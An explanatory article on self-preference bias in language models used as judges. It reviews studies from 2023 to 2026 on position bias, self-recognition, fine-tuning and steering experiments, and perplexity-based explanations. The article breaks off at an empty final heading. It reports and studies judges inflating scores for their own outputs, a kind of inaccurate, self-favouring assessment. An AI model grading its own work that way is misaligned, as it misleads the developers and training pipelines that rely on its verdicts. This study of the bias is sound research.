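# Self-preference bias when language models judge their own outputs

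## What it means for a language model to judge its own output

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate text it generated above text from other sources. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading of other language models' work. A developer prompts a model with a question and one or more answers, asks which answer is better or how good an answer is, and records the reply. A model used this way is called a judge. Often the judge also wrote one of the answers, and since 2023 researchers have been studying whether it then grades fairly.

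### Why models grade models

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it can't decide which of two travel posts about Hawaii is more engaging. People can, but they are slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

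In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice of using language models as judges its usual name and its first systematic test. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, though this doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

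Developers have since started using judges outside benchmarks and leaderboards, to screen content for quality, review code and comment on scientific papers. They also use judges to train new models. A judge scores the new model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well, so a bias in the judge's scores can pass to the new model.

### How a judge gives a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks one. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the first answer, the second, or a tie. They also tell it to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

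A bare letter hides how close the decision was. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Where researchers have access to these probabilities, they can read the verdict from them. This is what Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did. They took the probabilities of the two tokens that stand for the two options and rescaled them to add up to one:

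score for text 1 = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

If the model puts 0.6 on "1", 0.2 on "2" and the rest on other tokens, the first text scores 0.75.

Alternatively, the judge can rate a single text, say from one to five. Here too, the judge's probabilities can be used to get a finer score, by averaging the five ratings, each weighted by its probability. A judge that puts 0.1 on three, 0.6 on four and 0.3 on five gives the text 4.2. To compare such ratings with pairwise results, Panickssery and colleagues divided the rating of the judge's own text by the sum of the two ratings. If the judge gives its own text 4.2 and a rival's text 3.8, the result is 0.525, so even a visible difference in ratings ends up close to one half.

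Scoring each output on its own requires fewer judgments than comparing outputs in pairs when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But single scores may miss small differences that a direct comparison reveals.

With either method, the developer can include a reference answer in the prompt, which helps a great deal in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten mathematics questions in 20 trials, and it accepted them in 14. The wrong answers sometimes misled it even on problems it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and then received its solution as a reference, the failures fell to three. But because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, such a reference does not help when the judge cannot solve the problem.

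### Position bias, and asking twice

The order of the answers affects the verdict, even if the prompt tells the judge to ignore it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.

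Most newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers, but some are not. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for 21 judges. The distance was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Judges can also favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of judges comparing summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order was swapped. On 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second both times, and on one it chose whichever came first.

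*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the effect is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This complicates research on self-preference, because a small bias toward the judge's own answer would decide the outcome in those same close pairs.

Single scoring has this problem too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Changing the order of the criteria changed which candidate scored highest on 15 to 41% of prompts.

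When a model compares two outputs, the usual way to correct for order bias is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if both verdicts agree, and otherwise call a tie. Panickssery and colleagues average the two scores instead.

The following invented numbers show how the averaging works. A judge reads pairs made up of one of its own texts and one by a rival model. It gives its own text 0.8 when that text comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, and position moves the score by 0.15 in either direction. The rival then judges the same pairs and gives its own texts 0.55, whereas the first judge's average left them only 0.35. If the two judges agreed about quality, the scores they gave their own texts would add up to 1, whichever model wrote better. These add up to 1.20, so at least one judge rates its own work too highly.

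We cannot tell from the sum which judge is wrong. If the first model's texts deserve 0.65, the first judge is accurate and the rival accounts for the whole error of 0.20. If the two models' texts are equally good, the first judge is off by 0.15 and the rival by 0.05. Still, the calculation needs no human ratings, which is why Panickssery and colleagues could report self-preference from pairwise scores alone. Among GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, the scores for every pair of judges summed to more than 1.

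If a judge gives 0.95 to whatever comes first and 0.05 to whatever comes second, averaging over both orders gives its own work a score of 0.5, the same as for a judge with no preference. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its choice on 89% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and GPT-4 on 25%. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also counted only the pairs on which a judge made the same choice in both orders, and still found self-preference.

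### What "self" and "preference" mean

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output generated by the same model, whatever the cause and whether or not the favour is deserved. Researchers are inconsistent about whether undeserved favour is part of the meaning. Panickssery and colleagues mention only the favouring in their formal definition, but add in their abstract that human annotators consider the texts equally good. A model that writes better than its rivals and recognises good writing will show self-preference under the formal definition, but not under the one in the abstract.

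Distinguishing earned from unearned self-preference requires a reference verdict, which is an independent judgment of which output is better. For a program, this can be the result of running tests, and for a mathematics problem, the known solution. Where nothing this reliable exists, researchers use human ratings or a panel of other models. Self-preference is unearned if the judge favours its own output when that output is worse according to the reference verdict. Some researchers call this "harmful" or "illegitimate" self-preference.

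Self-recognition is a model's measured ability to tell its own output from that of other models or people, and it is distinct from self-preference. The test is much like a pairwise comparison, except that the model is asked to pick the text it wrote rather than the better one. A model may favour its own texts without being able to recognise them, and testing whether recognition contributes to preference requires separate experiments.

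When a language model judges its own output, the judge and the author are the same underlying model running under different prompts. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. The judge usually has no memory of writing the text, because the writing happened in a separate session and the judging prompt contains only the finished text, often without an author's name.

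Self-preference therefore distorts a comparison only when the candidates have different authors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of building systems that look up documents before they answer, uses GPT-5.1 to write and judge the answers. Because GPT-5.1 wrote both answers in every pair, a bias toward its own output gives neither an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored a small sample as a check.

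### The first reports, 2023

The earliest figures come from the MT-bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited, and the researchers wrote that they "cannot determine" whether the models showed a bias. They expected a controlled test to be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

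The human votes in that study are an imperfect measure of quality. When voters disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its reasoning, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may therefore have been partly right to rate its own answers higher than the voters did.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 15 models answer 50 questions and then judge every pair of answers in both orders, with the answers labeled by aliases such as "System Star" and "System Square". GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 78% of cases and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, in 58%. Choosing at random gave 24%, about what would be expected if a preference counts only when it holds in both orders.

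When the prompt gave the models' real names, the two figures fell to 6% for GPT-4 and 17% for ChatGPT. Panickssery and colleagues, whose own experiments found more self-preference in GPT-4, cite this study as finding the opposite. In the study's current version, ChatGPT ranks higher only when the answers carry real names. With anonymous answers GPT-4 ranks higher, which agrees with the later work. The fall to 6% is also weak evidence that GPT-4 favored its own answers less, because across all pairs with real names it chose by position in 79% of cases, against 23% with aliases, which left few stable choices of any kind.

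Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied an older kind of automatic grading in which the model never states a verdict. The score of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, each one given the tokens before it and the source article:

score = Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens, article)

Some evaluators score a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it. In one study, researchers built 20 such evaluators from six groups of models, including BART, T5 and GPT-2, and scored summaries of 500 news articles from each of two collections. The evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries generated by the same model they were built on, and the effect was stronger when the evaluator and the generator also matched in size and additional training. It was weaker when the evaluator compared the summary with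 a human-written summary instead of with the article.

This result is less surprising than the title suggests. A model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own summaries are bound to do fairly well on a measure of probability. Many of the evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries, which confounded the comparison. Liu and colleagues used human ratings to check whether the favoured summaries were better, but the ratings covered few summaries and left out many of the models, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from them. They advised against using a model to grade its own output.

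None of the three studies could rule out that the favoured text was the better one. Koo and colleagues concede that a strong model such as GPT-4 has good reason to choose its own answer over one from a weak model such as RedPajama. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, rechecked examples from earlier findings against a baseline for the judge's own competence, only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

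## The 2024 experiments that tied self-preference to self-recognition

The studies of 2023 counted how often judges favoured their own output but did not explain why. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They asked each of three models two questions about the same texts: which one was better, and which one the model had written. They then trained two of the models to identify their own writing more accurately and checked whether their preferences also changed.

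### Two questions about the same summaries

The texts were summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people, and CNN/DailyMail (CNN) pairs its articles with three or four short highlights. Llama 2 (seven billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised every article in the same format. The researchers standardised punctuation and capitalisation so that these would not reveal the author.

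Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one prompt it had to pick the summary it preferred, and in the other the summary it had written. Both prompts included the article and an instruction to answer with only "1" or "2". As before, the scores are averages over both orders of the summaries.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The other two models scored close to chance. On the averaged scores, where 0.5 means no ability, GPT-3.5 reached 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN, and Llama 2 reached 0.514 and 0.505. All three found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. The models' ranking depends on the texts. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 did better than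 GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

The preferences were just as uneven. GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN. GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.582 on XSUM but 0.431 on CNN, where it favoured summaries by other authors. Llama 2's scores were within about 0.01 of 0.5 on both datasets. Before any training, most of the self-preference came from GPT-4, the most capable of the three. The researchers had no reference judgments to compare against, so they couldn't tell whether its summaries deserved the higher scores.

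The shares of answers that changed with the order, from 25% for GPT-4 to 89% for Llama 2, are averages over both questions. GPT-4's answers changed less often when it was asked which summary it preferred (23% of XSUM pairs and 9% of CNN pairs) than when it was asked which one it had written (31% and 38%). Llama 2 chose by position on every CNN pair when asked which summary it had written.

Panickssery and colleagues also showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered yes too often.

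### Training models to recognise their own summaries

A correlation across three models is weak evidence, so the researchers used fine-tuning to change the models' ability to recognise their own outputs. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples.

The researchers split each collection into 500 articles for training and 500 for testing. For each training article, they paired the model's own summary with each of three alternatives, two by other models and one by a person. They asked the model which summary it had written, and training raised the probability of the correct digit. On the test articles, they asked the trained model this question and the one about preference, on which it had received no training.

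They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in this way, including some versions on only two or ten examples, and tested every version on both collections. For comparison, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one that scored as more readable on a standard formula. They also trained two more control models, one to always answer "1" and one to answer at random.

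The main scores for GPT-3.5 were as follows.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own summaries, XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Own summaries, CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, XSUM | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
| Length, CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
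| Vowels, XSUM | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.416 | 0.326 |
| Vowels, CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, XSUM | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.531 |
| Readability, CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Training models to recognise authorship raised both their self-recognition and their self-preference scores, and the effect carried over from one dataset to another. After GPT-3.5 was trained only on XSUM, its score for recognising its own CNN summaries rose from 0.481 to 0.738, and its score for preferring them rose from 0.431 to 0.750. The main result of the study by Panickssery and colleagues was that recognition and preference scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, with one point for each trained model.

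The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. The researchers write that both models passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but their table lists no recognition score above 0.80 for a Llama 2 trained on its own summaries. One control row must also contain an error. It lists a score of 0.949 on CNN for the Llama 2 that learned to answer "1" every time, but by a separate count the same model chose by position on 98% of pairs, which would keep its average well below 0.949.

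They also looked at individual articles. For each pair of summaries, they had the model's confidence that it wrote its own summary and its confidence that this summary was better. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two confidence scores agree in how they rank the articles, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, τ was 0.41 before training and 0.74 after training on 500 XSUM articles. This means that for two articles drawn at random, the one where the model was more confident of its authorship also had the stronger self-preference about 70% of the time before training and 87% after.

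But most of that rise came from the first two training examples, which brought τ to 0.69 while lifting recognition only from 0.535 to 0.631. For Llama 2 on XSUM, τ fell from 0.73 to 0.58 after training. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the correlation on single articles does not change meaningfully as recognition improves. They limit their causal claim to whole models, saying that a model that is better at recognising itself favours itself more.

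### Swapping the labels

In another experiment, which needed no training, the researchers added a bracketed authorship label to each summary. The labels were correct in one condition and swapped in the other, so that the rival's summary carried the judge's name.

On XSUM, the swap led GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to favour the summary labelled as their own. GPT-4's score for the summaries it had written fell from 0.73 to 0.32, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The swap made little difference on CNN, where GPT-4's score fell from 0.94 to 0.89 and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.40. Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset.

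GPT-4 had a much stronger preference on CNN without labels, which may be why a label could not overturn it. The XSUM result shows that information about authorship can change a verdict, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary judging, where the prompt names no author and the judge would have to infer the author from the text. A label may also act as a hint about quality, since "GPT-4" names a strong model. Later label studies examine this more closely.

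### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery and colleagues trained the control models to check that fine-tuning alone did not produce the link between self-recognition and self-preference. They found that the control models fall on the same line as the other models and took this as support for their claim, but the result can also be read as a problem for that claim.

The GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN summary scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference. Its training had nothing to do with authorship or quality, yet it gave almost the same answers to both questions and usually chose the other author's text. Perhaps it kept picking the longer summary whatever the prompt asked, which would produce two scores far below 0.5 if GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter. The model trained on its own summaries may similarly have learned to pick a certain kind of text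 and kept picking it when the question changed. This is more likely because the two prompts differ in only a few sentences.

Greater confidence could also raise both recognition and preference scores. Suppose a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.6 on 70% of pairs and 0.4 on the other 30%, for an average score of 0.54. If training makes it more confident, so that 0.6 becomes 0.95 and 0.4 becomes 0.05, the average rises to 0.68 even though its choices stay the same. The researchers found that training did make the models more confident.

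Confidence can't explain the whole rise, because the score in this example could never pass 0.70, while the trained GPT-3.5 reached 0.896. Its choices also changed. Before training, it picked its own XSUM summary in both orders on 27% of pairs when asked about authorship and on 30% when asked for a preference. After training on XSUM, both figures were 85%.

In their discussion of limits, Panickssery and colleagues reply to the worry that shared factors affect both self-recognition and self-preference. They argue that if a model uses wordiness to recognise its own text, then wordiness is part of how recognition works, and its effect on both measures does not count against their claim. This reply is fair if the model uses the feature to form a belief about authorship and then prefers the text because of that belief. The length-trained model could fit this account if it came to take longer texts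 for its own and favoured them for that reason. But the scores would look the same if the feature led directly to both answers. A third question could separate the two accounts. If the trained model also picked its own summary when asked which one is worse, or which one mentions more place names, the cause would be a habit of choosing that summary rather than a belief about who wrote it.

The researchers also considered the reverse explanation, that a model recognises its summaries because they are better. If fine-tuning had improved the summaries, that might have raised both the self-recognition and self-preference scores. So they had the models compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning. Excluding a few fine-tuned models that wrote only the characters "1" and "2", the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly against them, and only 22% of the comparisons gave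 a preference above 0.51.

This rules out better writing as the explanation for the rise, but it doesn't rule out a different kind of reverse causation. When asked which text is its own, a model may name the one it thinks is better, in which case recognition scores would measure preference from the start.

Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. They write that proof would need tools for examining how a model works inside, which did not yet exist for language models. They also acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries, so some of the preference may be justified and the measured effect may overstate the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues later compared judges with a control group, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. As a next step, Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's texts until it can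 no longer recognise them, then checking whether the preference disappears.

### Changing claims of authorship from inside the model

Later in 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery (Nina, not Arjun, who led the summary study) looked inside a model for the source of its claims of authorship in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They studied the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta whose internal values researchers can read and change. The base version has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

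When shown pairs of texts, the chat model could tell its own writing from human writing in all four of the researchers' collections, and from other models' writing in three. But its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing, but could tell it from other chat models' writing only very weakly or not at all. The researchers suggest that chat models write alike because they go through similar training.

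Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the models on single texts, checking whether each gave a higher probability to "Yes, I wrote this" after its own text than after a human one. The chat model was right 57% of the time on CNN, 61% on XSUM and 66% on a set of text continuations. Its 52% on a fourth set was not reliably better than guessing. The base model stayed near 50% on all four. They infer that the chat model learned what its own writing looks like during later training. They found little sign that it judged by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, although perplexity would have been a good clue.

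The researchers next looked for the signal inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They recorded these for 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly. They averaged the activations separately for the model's own texts and the human texts, then took the difference between the two averages. They also removed the parts of this difference that were associated with answering "A" or "B", or "yes" or "no". The result was a direction, a pattern that researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them while the model runs.

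Adding the pattern in layers 14 to 16, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text it saw, including human ones, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the model attributed an article about election lawsuits to a professional journalist, but said it had written the article itself after the researchers added the pattern. When they removed the pattern at layer 16, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, while answers on unrelated tasks did not change. Applying the pattern only to the text as the model read it, and not to its answer, also changed the model's claims and could switch which of two texts it picked as its own.

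Ackerman and Panickssery have causal evidence that a pattern inside the model affects its claims of authorship, but they did not test whether the pattern also affects its judgments of quality. Adding the pattern to one of two texts and asking the model which is better would come close to the experiment that the summary study lacked.

The pattern also might not represent "me". The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, and those that activate it least are unpleasant or highly technical, so it may represent text that sounds like a chat assistant. A judge that relied on that pattern would favour assistants' text over people's but show little preference for its own text over another assistant's.

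### Ten models that mostly failed to recognise themselves

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition in newer and larger models. They tested ten, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words when prompted for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts, one at a time, and answered whether it had written each one and which of the ten models was the author.

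On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Both figures are below the 90% that a model would score by always answering no, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes. GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, identified nearly half of all the texts as its own.

When asked which model wrote a text, the models were correct between 10% and 11% of the time, where random guessing gives 10%. Their answers were heavily skewed toward GPT and Claude models, which they named in 94.0% of answers for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time. At most five of the ten models ever named themselves. Telling the models in advance that the author was one of the ten barely helped.

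In the reasoning they could read, Bai and colleagues found that the models associated good writing with a few well-known developers. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a phrase that GPT-5 treated as typical of Claude, but Gemini had written the text and used the phrase more often than Claude did. GPT-5 also dismissed its own name on the list as fake, reasoning that no such model had been released. Some of the failures therefore occur because models don't recognize the names of current models. Yet when asked who they were, nine of the ten always named their own family, while the tenth, GLM, called itself Claude half the time.

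Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is not the main cause of self-preference. They reason that if a model can't recognise its own text, it can't be favouring that text for being its own. They think judges are more likely responding to familiar features of style.

The argument assumes that their tests would have detected the kind of recognition that matters to a judge, but they may not have. A model with a weak ability to recognize its own texts can score below the 90% baseline. For example, a model that says yes to 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's can tell them apart to some degree, but its accuracy is only 76%. A model may also refuse to claim a text out of caution. GPT-5 sometimes answered no on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty would be wrong, and Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may train models not to claim it. A judge also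 often sees two texts side by side, which gives it more information than a single text does.

### Why the tests disagree

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), by Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, tested ten models with "security questions" that the models had written themselves, a method based on how people verify their identity. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of its source.

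In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) investigated why some studies find that models recognize their own text and others don't. They tested 21 models released in 2024 and 2025 on summaries, conversations, safety questions and programs. They showed the models texts both in pairs and one at a time, and asked about authorship and quality in almost the same words. For single texts, they gave equal weight to a model's own work and others' work, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.5. The imaginary model above, with 76% accuracy, would score 0.6.

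The format of the test strongly affected the results. When shown their own text beside another model's, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised their own about 80% of the time or more in every domain. When shown a single text, most models scored much closer to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth. The weakest models did worse than chance in pairs because they regularly picked the other model's text as their own.

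St. Amand and colleagues explain this by the tendency, described earlier by Davidson and colleagues, of models to claim the text they think is better. To measure this tendency, they used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. The higher a model was rated relative to its rival, the more accurately it picked its own text, and against much higher-rated rivals its accuracy fell below chance. The rating gap accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy.

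When models judged texts in pairs, their recognition and preference scores were also closely related, with one accounting for 61 to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the domain. This resembles the linear relationship found in 2024, but these models had received no special training. Preference could be driving recognition here, since models tend to claim the better text as their own. The 2024 test for reverse causation does not rule this out, because it only measured whether the trained models wrote better summaries.

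The habit doesn't fully explain how well models recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would identify its own text against a rival with the same rating. The estimates averaged 60% for pairs of texts and 54% for single texts. For pairs, the estimate was reliably above 50% for 17 of 23 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.1 (72%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75%). This suggests some recognition beyond judgments of quality, but an overall rating is a rough guide to the quality of a particular text, and the researchers did not control for length or correctness.

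They also repeated the training experiment with three newer models. They had each trained model rank many models' answers to 805 instructions, rather than choose between two texts. After training on conversation pairs, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B moved its own up by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven versions of the training.

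The researchers also tested the cause more directly by training GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. When they trained Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. They argue that if the preference depended on style alone, training a model to claim another model's text would not have raised that text's ranking.

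This is better evidence than the 2024 controls, partly because ranking many answers is a different task from picking one of two, so a habit learned on one is less likely to carry over to the other. But it doesn't rule out such a habit, because training a model to claim Qwen's text also rewards it for selecting text in Qwen's style. A useful control would reward the same selections under a neutral question, such as which text belongs to group B. If the rankings then shifted just as much, the shift would not depend on the claim of authorship.

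### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models seem to be better at identifying authors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent models can name the human or AI author of a single text. The models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The ten models of 2025 had failed at a similar task, but the conclusion Bai and colleagues drew from that failure may not hold for current judges.

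A second study, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), tested whether models could tell who wrote political analyses, a task where guessing would score 20%. Claude, without training for the task, correctly labelled 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a neutral comparison, scored about 24% overall. Claude's score on its own texts could partly reflect a tendency to answer "Claude", as with GPT-4.1 in the earlier study, though it did not give that answer indiscriminately, since it also identified most of GPT's texts.

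Some results that look like self-recognition measure a broader skill. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs asked models to tell AI text from human text. GPT-4 got 52% right, and by early 2026 both GPT and Claude models were above 90%, on a sample of only 100 examples. A judge with this skill could favour AI writing over human writing, but the skill would not help it favour its own writing over another model's. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, tests self-recognition more directly. They had one model edit part of a story by another, then asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. All six models tested did better than chance, though how much better depended heavily on which model had done the editing.

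*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, separates two skills that most of these experiments combine. The model first sees one text it wrote and one a human wrote, and has to say which author it is. It then sees a new pair and matches each text to its author. A model could do well at the matching by comparing styles, even if it didn't know which style was its own.

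Models may also react to their own text without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how certain models were about what to write next after reading different texts. Chat models were more certain after text they had generated than after text from other models, even when all the models had written in the voice of a pirate or a scientist. The researchers suggest that how likely the model finds the text and how much of its training went into text of that kind both contribute. Neither requires the model to identify an author, so a judge could respond differently to its own writing because the writing is familiar, even if it answers "no" when asked whether it wrote it.

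## Whether judges favour familiar text rather than their own

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges overrate text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually the most predictable text it reads, so on this account self-preference would appear even in a judge that can't tell one author from another.

### Perplexity

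Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and the earlier tokens include the question that the text answers. A mean log-probability of −0.5 per token gives a perplexity of e^0.5, or 1.65. A mean of −1.5 gives e^1.5, or 4.48, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. A model certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

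The same text can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another, partly because of its style. An answer can also be predictable to a model because it contains the claims that model would have produced, including the wrong ones.

### Equally familiar answers by the judge and by others

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, along with people's votes on the answers. The judges were eight models whose answers appear in the data: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models from 2023 (Vicuna in two sizes, Koala, Dolly, StableLM and a model from the OpenAssistant project). The researchers averaged the scores over both orders of the answers.

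To measure bias, they compared how often a judge agreed with the voters in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voters preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voters preferred the other)

Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them (42.5%). This gap of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also showed clear bias, while the other judges had gaps close to zero, three of them slightly negative.

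This measure can exaggerate bias when one model wins most of its comparisons. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They would then vote for GPT-4 in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the data, but about two thirds of their votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A judge that never erred would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it. Its measured bias would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

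The test of familiarity does not depend on this measure. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other. They sorted the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the voters chose the same answer as the winner. Both Vicuna models, Koala and the OpenAssistant model favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did. So did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which judged the same answers but had written none of them.

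Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge should choose its own answer more often than someone else's equally predictable answer. The two rates were about the same for all six open judges except Dolly and StableLM. For all six, their own answers were more predictable on average than other models' answers, and the researchers conclude that this is probably why judges favour their own work.

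The evidence covers fewer cases of self-preference than the conclusion suggests. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they had to leave out the judge with by far the largest bias. Of the four judges that behaved as predicted, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B showed much self-preference.

For GPT-4 they offer a looser explanation based on style. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that it cannot see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gives a list straight away. The voter and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 may rate answers more highly when they match the style it learned in training. That would be a kind of familiarity, but they did not measure it.

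### What each account predicts

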